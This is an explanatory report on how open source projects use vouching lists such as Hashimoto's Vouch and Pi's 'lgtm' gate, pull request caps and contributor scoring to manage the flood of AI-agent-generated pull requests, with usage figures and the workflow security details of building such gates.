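# Vouching networks for establishing trust in AI-generated code contributions

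## Why projects began asking who sends the code

In a vouching network, people whom a software project already trusts record statements, called vouches, that a named person may contribute code, and the project rejects changes from anyone without one. These networks are used in open source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Open source projects have accepted code from strangers for decades. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can write and submit code with little or no human involvement, have made changes easy to send, but reading them is still slow. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a program that keeps and enforces lists of vouched people. Some projects now hope to share their lists as a web of trust.

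### From pull request to release

Many open source projects keep their code on GitHub. Each project has one main copy of its code, which only people with write access can change directly. The maintainers, who run the project and decide what goes into it, have this access and can grant it to others. Outside contributors, who do not have write access, make their own copy of the code, edit it, and open a pull request to ask the maintainers to add the edits to the main copy.

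Opening a pull request does not change the project's code. Usually, a server first builds the software with the proposed change and runs the project's tests. Then a maintainer reads the change. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) points out that reviewers consider whether a change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture as well as whether it is correct, and there may be several rounds of questions and revisions. Finally, someone with write access either merges the change into the main copy or closes the pull request.

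Most users see none of this until the next release. To make the release, a maintainer packages the current code as a numbered version and uploads it to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI from which other software downloads the libraries it depends on. Uploading requires a registry credential, which is separate from write access on GitHub, and in a small project perhaps one person has it.

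An outside contributor holds no permission at any stage, but can open a pull request without anyone's consent and so take up some of a maintainer's time. For most of GitHub's history, projects had only temporary ways to prevent that. In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or switch them off, and in June it added a cap on how many a user without write access can have open at once. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a pull request that an agent opens counts against its user's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust by adding them to a list.

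### Effort as a filter

Projects could let anyone submit code for so long because contributing took work. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes the era when contributors sent code by mailing list and had to subscribe, learn the group's habits, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. This didn't guarantee good code, but it meant that most senders had engaged with the project. It also shut people out, and many projects tried to make contributing easier. Pull requests did much to help, as did labeling some tasks as suitable for beginners.

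Before language models, a plausible change took hours and some knowledge of the codebase. A maintainer could infer that the sender had spent those hours, and people who spend hours on a project they do not own usually mean well and will answer questions about their work. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, add that the effort required also limited reviewers' workload, because only so many people were willing to make it. On a mailing list for open source mentors, whose archive Afroz and colleagues read, one writer recalled that mistakes in a patch used to show what the contributor had misunderstood, and complained that language models now hide those signs.

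Once a tool can produce a plausible change in seconds, the change itself is no longer evidence of any of this. Reviewing it still takes almost as much work as before.

Projects cared who sent the code before coding agents existed. GitHub notes that the Linux kernel has long worked on a "web of trust" philosophy and that projects were sorting out noisy bug reports well before generative AI. Raskin and colleagues summarize research from before coding agents, which found that a contributor's reputation and earlier dealings with the project affected whether maintainers accepted a pull request. But this judgment was informal, and maintainers typically made it while looking at the code. Vouching makes the judgment explicit and moves it to before anyone has read the change.

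### How large the flood is

According to GitHub, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023. The monthly average for 2025 was 43.2 million, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse*, and by mid-2026 GitHub put the monthly figure above 90 million. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing the 2026 *Octoverse*, reports that AI agents started 17 percent of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40 percent in September, when the count reached 110 million. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports the same share, along with 17.9 billion code uploads in the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

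These totals are a poor measure of what open source maintainers face, though. They generally include private repositories (a repository stores one project's code), where a company's own staff send changes to each other. Growth in merged pull requests also doesn't show growth in junk, because somebody accepted each one. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* gives a narrower measure, the number of uploads and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. That number rose 16 percent from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the fastest quarterly growth since early lockdown in 2020, when it rose 21 percent.

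Raskin and colleagues, at the University of Namur in Belgium, tried to count slop, meaning low-value contributions that maintainers judge to be AI-generated. They searched 10,000 of the most popular and mature repositories on GitHub for pull requests with terms such as "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title or label, because maintainers often rename or tag a pull request this way when they reject it. The search covered pull requests up to the end of July 2026 and returned 1,959 matches. One researcher read them and discarded 173 false positives, such as those where "slop" meant something else in that project. The remaining 1,786 pull requests came from 76 projects.

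The earliest flagged pull request dates from July 2024, and for about a year there were only a handful each month. The monthly count then reached 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. Of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, eleven were merged and 97.9 percent were closed without a merge, half of those within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed nine in ten of these, and bots or the senders themselves closed the rest. By comparison, Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen reported in 2014 that projects merged about 85 percent of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools.

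That contrast is less striking than it looks, because a maintainer who calls a pull request slop has usually already decided to reject it. The method therefore nearly guarantees a rejection rate close to 100 percent, and that rate doesn't measure how AI-written code fares in general. The figures on who is affected and who sends the pull requests are more informative.

Slop is concentrated in a few projects. Hugging Face's Transformers library for machine learning and Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, received 745 of the 1,786 cases, or about 42 percent. Half of the 76 affected projects had four or fewer. Raskin and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound because it leaves out projects that close slop silently or use another word for it. Part of the rise may also reflect wider use of the word "slop". Still, 76 projects in 10,000 is a small share. The researchers consider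 the feeling of being overwhelmed well founded in the worst-hit projects, but it is not yet widespread.

The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. The median account sent one and the mean was 1.66, though a single account sent 52. Even if every project on GitHub had shared one blocklist and barred each account everywhere as soon as a maintainer flagged it, at least 1,074 of the pull requests would still have arrived, because no account would have been barred before its first one. The blocklist could have stopped at most 40% of the total. This pattern favors approving contributors in advance over blocking them afterward, although it doesn't show how advance approval would affect honest first-time contributors.

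### An estimate that does not depend on labels

In a study led from Oregon State University, Afroz and colleagues looked for the flood of contributions without relying on anyone's use of the word "slop". Their title alludes to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which disables a service by swamping it with requests. They collected 1.2 million pull requests made between January 2023 and December 2025, excluding those from accounts marked as bots. The pull requests came from 294 widely used repositories that invite outside contributions, each with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity).

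The difficulty is that AI tools reached every project at about the same time, which leaves no untouched group to compare with. The researchers therefore built the comparison from the projects' own past. They added up the figures week by week and fitted a statistical model, a Bayesian structural time series, to 2023 and 2024 only. The model treats each weekly figure as an underlying level plus random variation. Run forward into 2025, it gives the counterfactual: the numbers to expect had things gone on as before, with a range of uncertainty around them. The estimated effect is the gap between what happened and that projection, as a share of the projection:

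effect = (observed − expected) / expected

The 294 projects received 6.80 percent more pull requests than expected, or about 520 more per week and 27,000 over the year. The share that maintainers merged was only 1.06 percent below expectation overall, but it was 18.18 percent below among one-time contributors, who sent exactly one pull request or issue (a bug report or request) to a given project. For them, the share fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly a half to two fifths.

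The case for screening strangers is strong and rests largely on that last number. But in the same table of results, one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week. Recurring contributors sent nearly all the rest, and maintainers merged a smaller share of theirs too, 3.45 percent below expectation. Two contributions to one project are enough to count as recurring, so some of these people may be exactly the ones maintainers would like to keep out. Even so, most of the extra pull requests that maintainers had to read in 2025 came from people whom the projects had seen before or would see again. A gate that checks newcomers only once would do little to reduce that work.

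The researchers could not see which pull requests involved AI, so the 6.80 percent also includes the effect of anything else that changed in 2025, such as ordinary growth of the platform. To check for false alarms, they reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. This test found no significant effect on pull requests, as it should, but it did find one on issues. Something was therefore already shifting in the issue figures, and the researchers advise caution about them. The data also stop in December 2025, before the months in which Raskin and colleagues counted most of their slop and before the agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled. The estimate is therefore probably too low for the end of 2026.

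### Better code and a longer queue

AI-written code has meanwhile been getting better. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives for SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows. He writes that AI-written fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. He runs two AI reviewers over each fix before reading it himself, and he is grateful that people who used to send complaints now send fixes that need some work. Some contributors still paste his comments into a chatbot and paste back the output, and he says that even an occasional one does damage.

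In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Andrew Lamb (2026) says he is overwhelmed by the number and size of pull requests to Apache DataFusion, a database query engine he helps maintain. Some contributors have sent more than ten in a day. His comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, while regular contributors wait weeks for him. Lamb used to put newcomers first, as an investment in the community. He now plans to favor people who use the software or have contributed before, changes that another contributor has approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere.

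Two maintainers are too few to generalize from, and their projects differ, but their accounts are compatible. Better models raise both the value of each pull request and the number that arrive, and even a good change needs somebody to decide whether the project wants it and will maintain it for years. Better agents would solve the problem of bad code, but Lamb complains mostly about the attention these changes require, and better agents may well make that problem worse. He also believes that most of the people sending him these changes mean well.

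### What "trust" has to cover

Maintainers who say they can no longer trust incoming code may mean any of three things. They may doubt that an account is being used by its apparent owner, which is a matter of logins, keys and stolen passwords. They may doubt that the person is competent and well-meaning, in which case a track record or a friend's word can help. Or they may doubt that the code is safe, which nobody can settle without examining it.

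A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a reassuring answer to the others. A thief who logs in with a respected developer's password appears to have that developer's excellent record. An honest, keen and identifiable student can submit an agent's work without understanding it. Someone using an anonymous account may send a flawless fix. Lamb's criteria address competence and good intentions, but they would not reveal that an old account had changed hands the week before. It helps to ask which of these doubts a proposed trust system for open source is meant to remove.

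The volume of pull requests from strangers should also be considered separately from the malice behind some of them. Maintainers gave possible malice as a reason in three of the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, and GitHub says that most contributors act in good faith. This doesn't show that malice is rare, because a skilled attacker takes care not to submit anything that looks like slop, and a malicious change that got through would not be flagged. Afroz and colleagues quote a practitioner's warning that some people build up realistic GitHub profiles to carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust and install.

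A filter also helps less against an attacker than against slop. Slop does harm in proportion to its volume, so a filter that stopped 95 percent of it would have cut the 342 flagged pull requests of May 2026 to about 17, and most maintainers would call the problem solved. An attacker needs to get through only once and can come back under another name, so the same filter would only delay them.

There are four main positions on what to do. Supporters of vouching want existing members to admit newcomers by name, so that maintainers spend their time only on people someone has vouched for. Others would compute a reputation score from a contributor's public record and use it to sort or block pull requests, which doesn't require anyone to know the contributor. A third group would judge a change by its tests, evidence and review, regardless of who or what wrote it. Finally, those who worry most about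 supply-chain attacks would focus on securing releases, including the accounts and systems that publish packages, because that is where bad code reaches the people who install it.

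## The case for vouching: members admit newcomers

Supporters of vouching want to replace the filter that the effort of contributing used to provide. Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, makes this argument in the README (the introductory page) of Vouch. He writes that open source has always worked by trusting people and then verifying what they send. He says effort was the only filter his projects needed for more than 20 years, until AI tools removed it.

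Examining changes is the slow part of handling contributions, so Hashimoto would rather keep relying on trust, and record who is trusted, than have maintainers trust nobody and examine every change from scratch. Every project has maintainers and a larger group of active members who are probably trustworthy too. These people can vouch for others, and the project can turn everyone else away until someone vouches for them.

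The best reason to think vouching could work is that a vouch only lets a person open a pull request that a maintainer will read. It does not give the person write access, and a maintainer still decides whether to merge the change. If someone vouches for the wrong person, the project loses the time it takes to read a bad pull request, and a maintainer can then denounce the sender. Because a mistake does so little harm, maintainers have no reason to demand much before they vouch, though it would be reckless to give out write access this freely.

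Vouching for a person also covers all of their later pull requests, so a maintainer doesn't have to start again with each change. How many hours this saves depends partly on how many newcomers come back. Nobody has to work out whether AI wrote the code, which is often hard to tell. Hashimoto uses AI tools himself. According to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, most mornings he gives new issues to an AI agent for a first look, with a hit rate of about 10 to 20 percent.

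Vouching mainly addresses doubts about a person's competence and good intentions. It does not reveal a stolen account, and the code still needs review.

### From "lgtm" to Vouch

The idea came from Pi, Mario Zechner's open source coding agent. In January 2026 Zechner read a post by the makers of tldraw, a drawing library, about outside contributions in the age of coding agents. He took it as a hint that projects may no longer need code from outsiders at all. He thought this might suit established projects but not new ones, where a code contribution shows what its author can do. He was the only person with write access to Pi and was looking for people who could eventually share the work.

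Zechner built his gate with a coding agent on January 18, and Traces hosts the log of the session. A text file lists the usernames of approved contributors. One workflow, a script that GitHub runs when a given event happens, closes any pull request from anyone not on the list. Another adds a person to the list when a collaborator replies "lgtm" ("looks good to me") to an issue that the person opened. Newcomers therefore describe what they want to do before they send any code.

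Zechner did not want past contributors to start again, so he had the agent fill the list from the project's history. The agent first looked at who had written merged pull requests and found 19 people. Zechner noticed that GitHub showed more than 80 contributors. A second count, based on who had written the code itself, produced the 81 people who went on the list.

According to Pi's contributing guide, the issue step let maintainers filter contributions early. The guide did not forbid AI-written code, but it required contributors to understand their changes, which they could do by questioning an agent until they knew the edge cases and effects.

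Meanwhile Hashimoto was trying a different policy at Ghostty, his terminal emulator (a program that provides a window for typing commands). Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026) quotes his January 22 announcement that Ghostty would accept AI-assisted pull requests only for issues the maintainers had already accepted, close all unsolicited ones, and ban people who used AI badly. To enforce such a policy, maintainers have to know which pull requests involved AI, but they don't need to know this to check contributors against a list of people.

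Hashimoto created the Vouch repository on February 5, and Willison (2026) linked to the announcement in *Vouch*, a blog entry of February 7. In the announcement, posted as mitchellh, Hashimoto credited Pi's system, thanked Zechner, and wrote that Ghostty would adopt Vouch soon. By mid-February the README described Vouch as an experimental system in use by Ghostty. Hashimoto kept Pi's list and its approval by comment, added denouncing, made Vouch a separate tool for any project, and proposed that projects share their lists.

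### How Vouch works

Vouch keeps its records in a text file named VOUCHED.td, inside the project's repository. The file lists one username per line, in alphabetical order. A minus sign before a name means that the project has denounced that person, and a reason may follow the name. A prefix such as "github:" shows which platform the account belongs to. The extension stands for "Trustdown", a play on Markdown. Hashimoto intends to write a specification for these files so that different programs can exchange trust lists, but he wants Vouch to stabilize first.

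Vouch classifies any username as vouched, denounced or unknown. Unknown means the project has recorded no decision about that person.

Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a copy of the README from mid-February, describes a GitHub check that runs when someone opens or reopens a pull request. Bots and collaborators with write access pass automatically, whether or not their names are in the file. Exempting collaborators makes sense because they can already change the code, but exempting bots is harder to justify now that some coding agents open pull requests from bot accounts.

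For everyone else, Vouch looks up the name. A vouched person's pull request stays open and goes on to the usual tests and review. Projects can choose a strict setting, where only vouched people may contribute and Vouch can automatically close pull requests from both unknown and denounced people, or a lenient one, where Vouch blocks only denounced people. Automatic closing is optional, and a project can use Vouch just to report a person's status.

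Vouch 1.1.0 extended the check to issues, and Vouch 1.4.1 let projects write their own message for the people it turns away. That message matters because it will be the first reply many newcomers get from the project.

Maintainers can edit the file by hand, but they make most changes through comments. When a collaborator comments "vouch" on an issue or a discussion, Vouch adds the author to the file. "Vouch @" followed by a username adds someone else. "Denounce" works the same way, and both commands accept a reason. In discussions, "unvouch" removes a person from the file, so they become unknown again, according to Vouch's *Manage by Discussion*. If two maintainers vouch for people at the same time, Vouch tries to reconcile the two edits.

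At first only people with write access could use these commands. Vouch 1.2.0 extended them by default to people with GitHub's triage role, who can sort issues and pull requests but cannot change code. It also added a managers file, a second list in the same format, of people who may vouch for others whatever their GitHub role. A project can therefore let an active community member admit newcomers without giving them any power over the code. Vouch's *v1.4.0* (2026), released on February 19, can also vouch for everyone in a project's CODEOWNERS file, which records who is responsible for which parts of the code.

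Being vouched for does not by itself let a person vouch for others, so by default only the people in charge can admit newcomers. Because the list of vouched people and the managers file share a format, a project could presumably use its list of vouched people as the managers file, which would let everyone on it admit others.

### Why the gate needs careful building

When an outsider opens a pull request, GitHub normally gives the project's workflows read-only permission, because the outsider may have altered the code the workflows will run. A read-only workflow cannot close a pull request, so Pi's gate and Vouch both use a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the main project's version of the workflow and can give it write permission.

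This is safe as long as the workflow doesn't use the submitted code. If the workflow downloads and runs that code, for example to test it, a stranger's code has permission to change the project before anyone has read it. actions/checkout, GitHub's standard tool for downloading code into a workflow, won't fetch an outsider's code in this situation unless the project uses a setting that allows it.

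A gate needs the sender's username and the list, but not the submitted code. It must read the list from the project's main copy. If it read the version in the pull request, newcomers could let themselves in by adding their own names.

Comment commands raise a similar problem, since anyone can comment on a public issue. The first draft of Pi's gate had two mistakes of this kind, discovered when Zechner asked the agent to review its own work. The workflow accepted approvals from any member of the organization that owned the repository, even members with no access to the repository. It also looked for "lgtm" anywhere in a comment, so a maintainer who wrote "not lgtm" would have approved the person. The agent then made the rule so strict that it rejected Zechner's test comment, "lgtm need more boo". In the final version, the comment has to begin with "lgtm", and the workflow checks the commenter's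 actual permissions.

Some projects require a review before any change enters the main copy, which also stops Vouch from updating its own list. Vouch's *Cookbook* recommends creating a GitHub App, a separate identity with its own key, and exempting it from the rule. The workflow then has no permissions of its own and temporarily uses the app's. But the app can read and write the project's contents, so anyone who stole its key could change code without a review. A more cautious option is to have Vouch propose each change to the list as a pull request, which a person then merges.

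Projects that copy Vouch's sample workflows also have to trust its owner, because the workflows call the program by the label "v1", which the owner can move to newer code at any time. A project can avoid depending on the label by naming one exact version of the code, but then has to update it by hand.

### One file, three pull requests

Imagine a small project with this file:

```
# People who may open pull requests here
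github:alice
github:bruno
-github:chen Sent generated code he could not explain
github:dana
github:emil
```

Bruno, Chen and Farid each open a pull request. Bruno has fixed bugs in the project for years. Chen's change may well be good. Farid is a student who has found a real bug and has never contributed before. At this stage, Vouch checks only their names, not the quality of their code.

| Sender | Answer | If the project requires a vouch | If it blocks only denounced people |
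|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | vouched | stays open | stays open |
| Chen | denounced | closes | closes |
| Farid | unknown | closes | stays open |

Suppose the project requires a vouch and automatically closes pull requests from people without one. Bruno's pull request waits for a reviewer, who may still reject it. Chen gets no further unless a maintainer changes his entry. Farid opens an issue, introduces himself and describes the bug. Emil comments "vouch", but nothing happens, because he is only vouched and has no role in the project. Then Dana, who has the triage role, comments "vouch", and Vouch adds Farid's name to the file.

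Farid's pull request is still closed. Once a maintainer reopens it, or Farid opens a new one, the check runs again and lets it through. Pi's original gate ran only on newly opened pull requests, so a newcomer there had to submit the change again. The project won't need to repeat its short exchange with Farid when he sends his next fix.

### When two lists disagree

Without shared lists, Farid would have to introduce himself again at every other project that uses Vouch. Hashimoto's solution is to let projects read each other's lists, so that someone trusted by one can start contributing to another straight away. He hopes that projects with shared values will form a web of trust in which a vouch or a denouncement has "ripple effects" in other projects. This would help small projects most, since they could rely on the judgment of larger ones. Sharing only denouncements would achieve less, because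 most of the accounts that sent the slop Raskin and colleagues counted had only one flagged pull request.

Suppose the small project, which has vouched for Bruno, also reads the list of a larger project that has denounced him for abandoning two pull requests. Vouch's README says users can configure it to read other projects' lists, but neither the README nor the *Cookbook* gives a rule for which entry takes precedence.

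If a project's own entries always come first, Bruno keeps his place, and imported lists matter only for people the project hasn't listed. This rule best fits Hashimoto's insistence that each project decide for itself. The other two rules invite abuse. If any denouncement wins, one angry maintainer can shut a person out of every connected project. If any vouch wins, a spammer has to persuade only the most lenient project.

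Giving local entries priority doesn't resolve every conflict. Farid may be absent from the project's own list, vouched for in one imported list and denounced in another. The project could then treat him as unknown and ask him to introduce himself, which takes him little effort and doesn't require the maintainers to settle a dispute between people they don't know.

Projects may also mean different things by the same entry. One project might denounce people for sending any AI-written code, while Pi accepts such code from people who understand it. That denouncement would be of little use to Pi's maintainers unless they read the reason, and the file format makes reasons optional.

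An organization that keeps one list for all its projects avoids these conflicts. Vouch has supported this arrangement since version 1.1.0, and Hashimoto used it as his example when he announced the feature. A single list within one organization requires much less agreement than a web of independent projects does.

In February 2026, rosslazer announced vouchbook.dev on *Show HN*. The website collects every public VOUCHED.td file on GitHub and computes a score for each user, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. The next planned step was to let Vouch approve contributors automatically from these scores. This would turn local decisions into a global rating, so maintainers could admit people they don't know, and it would give people a reason to collect vouches for their own sake.

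### Use since February 2026

Eleven days after Hashimoto created it, the Vouch repository had 3,024 stars and 45 forks (copies made by other users). Starring a repository takes almost no effort, so these figures measure interest rather than use. In mid-February Hashimoto, again posting as mitchellh, wrote that more repositories were adopting Vouch "with success" and that he was hearing of positive results, but he gave no names or counts.

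NVIDIA's OpenShell project admits contributors in a similar way. In *Vouch request*, the user dvavili explained what they wanted to work on, a project member replied "/vouch", and an automatic message told dvavili that they could now submit pull requests. OpenShell may be running either Vouch with a different keyword or its own program. *To Ban or not to Ban* (2026), a study of how open source projects govern AI contributions, cites Vouch alongside a limit on pull requests from new contributors at Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through large systems.

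Not every maintainer who likes the idea of vouching has wanted to adopt a system for it. In June, nightt5879 offered Hmbown's project a ready-made gate based on Pi's model. Hmbown called the approval process thoughtful but held back from merging it (nightt5879 and Hmbown, 2026).

On April 28, Hashimoto (2026) announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* that the project would move because GitHub's outages were disrupting work almost every day. He had not yet chosen a new host, and he planned to keep a read-only copy on GitHub. The announcement does not mention Vouch. The VOUCHED.td file would work anywhere, but the ready-made checks and comment commands depend on GitHub, so Ghostty would need new ones to keep enforcing its vouching requirement.

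The outages also affect the gate, because Vouch's check runs on GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows. On the day Hashimoto wrote the post, an Actions failure had kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours. A pull request is open as soon as someone sends it and stays open until the check runs, so the gate does not work during an outage.

Six months later, Ghostty's release notes for *1.4.0* (2026) still pointed readers to GitHub for the project's code, issues and pull requests. The release included changes from 172 contributors over seven months. That is a healthy number for a project that had restricted contributions from newcomers, but the count doesn't separate newcomers from regulars or show whether Ghostty still runs Vouch.

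Pi's maintainers have published figures for their own gate, which is not Vouch but works on the same principle. In May 2026, *Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) reported that people outside Earendil, Pi's current owner, had sent 3,145 issues and pull requests in the previous 90 days. The gate closed 2,504 of them, about 80 percent, because the senders had no approval. The maintainers later reopened 17 percent of those. Including issues that stayed closed but led to a code change raises the share to 26 percent. Of the 714 pull requests the gate closed, the maintainers later merged 60, or about 8 percent.

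These figures partly support the case for the gate. Ronacher judged most of the incoming material to be bad, and a merge rate of 8 percent is far below the two fifths that Afroz and colleagues found for one-time contributors elsewhere. But this comparison overstates the case for the gate. Pi told newcomers not to open pull requests without approval, so the 714 came partly from people who had not read the rules or had ignored them. There are also no comparable figures from before the gate.

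However, about a quarter of what the gate closed turned out to be useful, which Pi's maintainers know because they kept checking. According to Pi's later guide, they will review automatically closed issues every day and reopen the worthwhile ones. A newcomer's contribution now starts out closed, and the maintainers get to it when they choose, so the gate changed the order of their work more than it reduced it. That relieves some of the pressure, but a project that used the same gate without reviewing what it closed would lose those useful contributions.

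### Is this gatekeeping?

Continue, a company that makes a coding assistant, criticized Ghostty's January policy for reversing two decades in which contributing to open source had only become easier. The same complaint applies to Vouch, which is designed to turn away people nobody has approved.

*Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (Rudra, 2026) quotes Hashimoto's reply from Vouch's FAQ. Hashimoto writes that there is no reason for getting vouched to be difficult. At his own projects, newcomers need only introduce themselves in an issue and describe how they would like to contribute, much as they would when joining any other group. Those who abuse the privilege face denouncement. He adds that each project that adopts Vouch sets its own policy.

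Vouching can keep open source open to newcomers because existing members can admit them after an introduction. An introduction takes a few minutes, far less time than it used to take to prepare a patch for a mailing list. Newcomers can also learn that a project doesn't want a feature before they build it.

The answer also depends on introductions remaining little work for maintainers, and Pi's experience is less encouraging there. An agent can write an introduction as easily as it can write code. Of the 2,504 items that Pi's gate closed, 1,790 were issues, and Ronacher complains in particular about reports that people had passed through an AI tool, which added confident but wrong explanations. Pi originally used issues as the way in for newcomers, but it now closes their issues automatically too. It has two levels of approval. "lgtmi" lets a person open issues, and "lgtm" lets them open both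 issues and pull requests.

Pi's guide now asks newcomers to write in their own voice and keep an issue to one screen. Weak issues may get no reply, and anyone who ignores the guide twice faces a permanent block. The maintainers deny that this is hostile and call the gate a guardrail against burnout and spam. They may be right, given the submissions they receive, but these rules go well beyond an introduction.

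The defense that each project sets its own policy has a similar weakness. Hashimoto does not dictate whom others should trust, but his assurance about easy introductions also covers only his own projects. Another project can install the same software, require a vouch, and leave newcomers' introductions unanswered for months.

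## The case for scoring contributors from their record

Introductions go unanswered when nobody has time to read them, and the people who would read them are usually already behind on pull requests. Supporters of scoring expect any list kept by hand to be neglected for the same reason, so they would rather use the record each contributor has already left. GitHub publicly shows an account's age, the pull requests its owner has opened and which ones maintainers merged. A program can look this up in seconds, even for a stranger, and nobody has to edit a file when the record changes.

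2ndSetAI's *Good Egg*, a program that scores the senders of pull requests, is one alternative to manual vouching. GitHub similarly said in June 2026 that it wanted to exempt people from its limits automatically so that maintainers would spend less time managing trust by hand.

### Caps and exemptions

GitHub's cap on open pull requests originally ignored the sender's record. A maintainer sets the limit, and anyone who reaches it has to wait until one of their pull requests is merged or closed. Drafts, which the sender has marked as unfinished, don't count. Since August, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, an organization has been able to set one limit for all its repositories.

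The cap makes contributors choose which of their changes they most want reviewed before a maintainer sees any of them. GitHub also expects it to prevent unneeded test runs. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, told GitHub that the cap made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said enthusiastic users had long sent the project many pull requests that needed nearly identical review. GitHub picked these quotes to promote the feature, so they show that some maintainers like it but not how much work it saves.

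The slop counts from Raskin and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how many slop pull requests a cap could have held back. The 76 affected projects had an average of 15.88 different slop senders each, or about 1,207 pairs of one sender and one project. Even the strictest cap, one open pull request per person per project, would have let through at least one from each pair, so it could have held back at most 579 of the 1,786 slop pull requests, or 32 percent. In Click, where 256 accounts sent 291 flagged pull requests, it could have held back at most 35. Even these figures are too high, because a sender can open another pull request as soon as a maintainer closes the last one, and maintainers often close slop within hours.

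A cap also doesn't stop many people from sending the same thing. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes a request for a mechanical change in Transformers that drew near-identical pull requests from 39 contributors. Each edited a different model file and could have stayed within a cap of one.

A cap in one project also does not affect someone who spreads their activity over many. A maintainer replying to GitHub's *Maintainer Month Update* complained of accounts that open 45 issues in 43 projects in one day. The maintainer wanted GitHub to put a "High Activity" label beside the name of anyone who had opened more than about 30 issues and pull requests in the past week. GitHub is considering limits that work across repositories. Such sprees seem uncommon among slop senders, since the 1,074 accounts in the Namur study each appeared in only 1.12 affected projects on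 average. But the study counted accounts only in projects that label slop, so it would have missed most of a spree.

According to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*, the bypass list exempts trusted contributors from the cap without giving them write access, and holds up to 100 people. That may be enough for a small project, but Pi's list had 81 names on its first day. Someone also has to keep the bypass list current, a chore that scoring is supposed to remove.

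GitHub added automatic exemptions on October 28, Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. Maintainers can exempt accounts that are at least a certain number of days old, or people who have had a certain number of pull requests merged in the repository. GitHub had also proposed exempting members of an organization.

Earlier merges in the same project are by far the strongest of these signals, because the project's own maintainers chose to accept the person's code after reading it. The exemption therefore works like a vouch that nobody had to write. Account age is weaker evidence because it shows only when someone signed up.

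The number of merged pull requests a maintainer requires for an exemption matters, though. Recurring contributors sent nearly all of the extra pull requests that Afroz and colleagues measured, so if one merged pull request is enough, the cap no longer applies to many of the people who fill the queue. A threshold of ten or twenty would exempt fewer of them, but it would also keep the cap on occasional contributors who do good work.

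The cap is gentle on newcomers because a contributor's record can only raise their limit. Farid, the student with no history, can open a pull request like anyone else, as long as he doesn't open too many at once. GitHub's older temporary limits, which last between 24 hours and six months, can shut him out altogether, because one setting blocks everyone who has never contributed to the project's main copy. Archestra, a company with an open source AI product, tried that setting and found that it blocked real developers as well as AI bots, including people who had signed up to work on a paid task.

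### Flags for new and unusually busy accounts

Some projects look for warning signs in the sender's profile. In Transformers, Raskin and colleagues found a bot that automatically flags pull requests and lists its common reasons, including a new GitHub account and an unusually high number of forks (copies of projects) within 24 hours. Fixing a bug requires only one fork, so a burst of them is a plausible sign that someone has pointed an agent at many projects.

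Maintainers in the study gave the sender's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82 pull requests, and bots did so for 12, all from Transformers. Together these are about 5 percent of the pull requests the researchers examined, but maintainers often gave no reason, so profiles may have influenced more decisions.

In April 2026, Hugging Face researchers wrote that they had first considered blocking people by account age or number of merged pull requests, which might work but would exclude new contributors. According to Hugging Face, many first-time contributors to Transformers are students and junior developers who believe they are helping by fixing a bug with an agent. Their accounts may well be new, and Hugging Face says it wants to teach them.

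A flag is milder than a block because a maintainer still makes the decision, but the maintainer may not look any further. Raskin and colleagues cite one Transformers pull request both as an example of the bot's flags and as an example of a change that maintainers closed without comment. This is only one case, but 339 of the 439 pull requests for which maintainers gave no reason were in Transformers and Click. Contributors who don't know why they were turned away can't correct a mistake, and newcomers who know that their account's age counted against them can only wait.

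The study also can't show how accurate the flags are, because it covers only pull requests marked as slop and leaves out good ones from equally new accounts.

Ready-made tools combine many such signs. The *anti-slop* program (devops-actions, 2026) checks each pull request against 34 rules covering the contributor's history as well as the description, the branch name and the files changed. It can close the pull request automatically, and 103 repositories used it in April 2026.

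### From flags to a number

A score sums up the record in one number. By default Good Egg uses the merge rate, the share of a person's finished pull requests that maintainers merged:

merge rate = merged / (merged + closed without a merge)

Someone with 42 merged and 14 closed pull requests has a merge rate of 42/56, or 0.75. Good Egg's default thresholds are 0.7 for high trust and 0.3 for medium trust. It posts its result as a comment on the pull request. It skips people who have already had a change merged in the project and reports "unknown" when there is too little data. For accounts under a year old, it adds a "Fresh Egg" notice that doesn't change the score.

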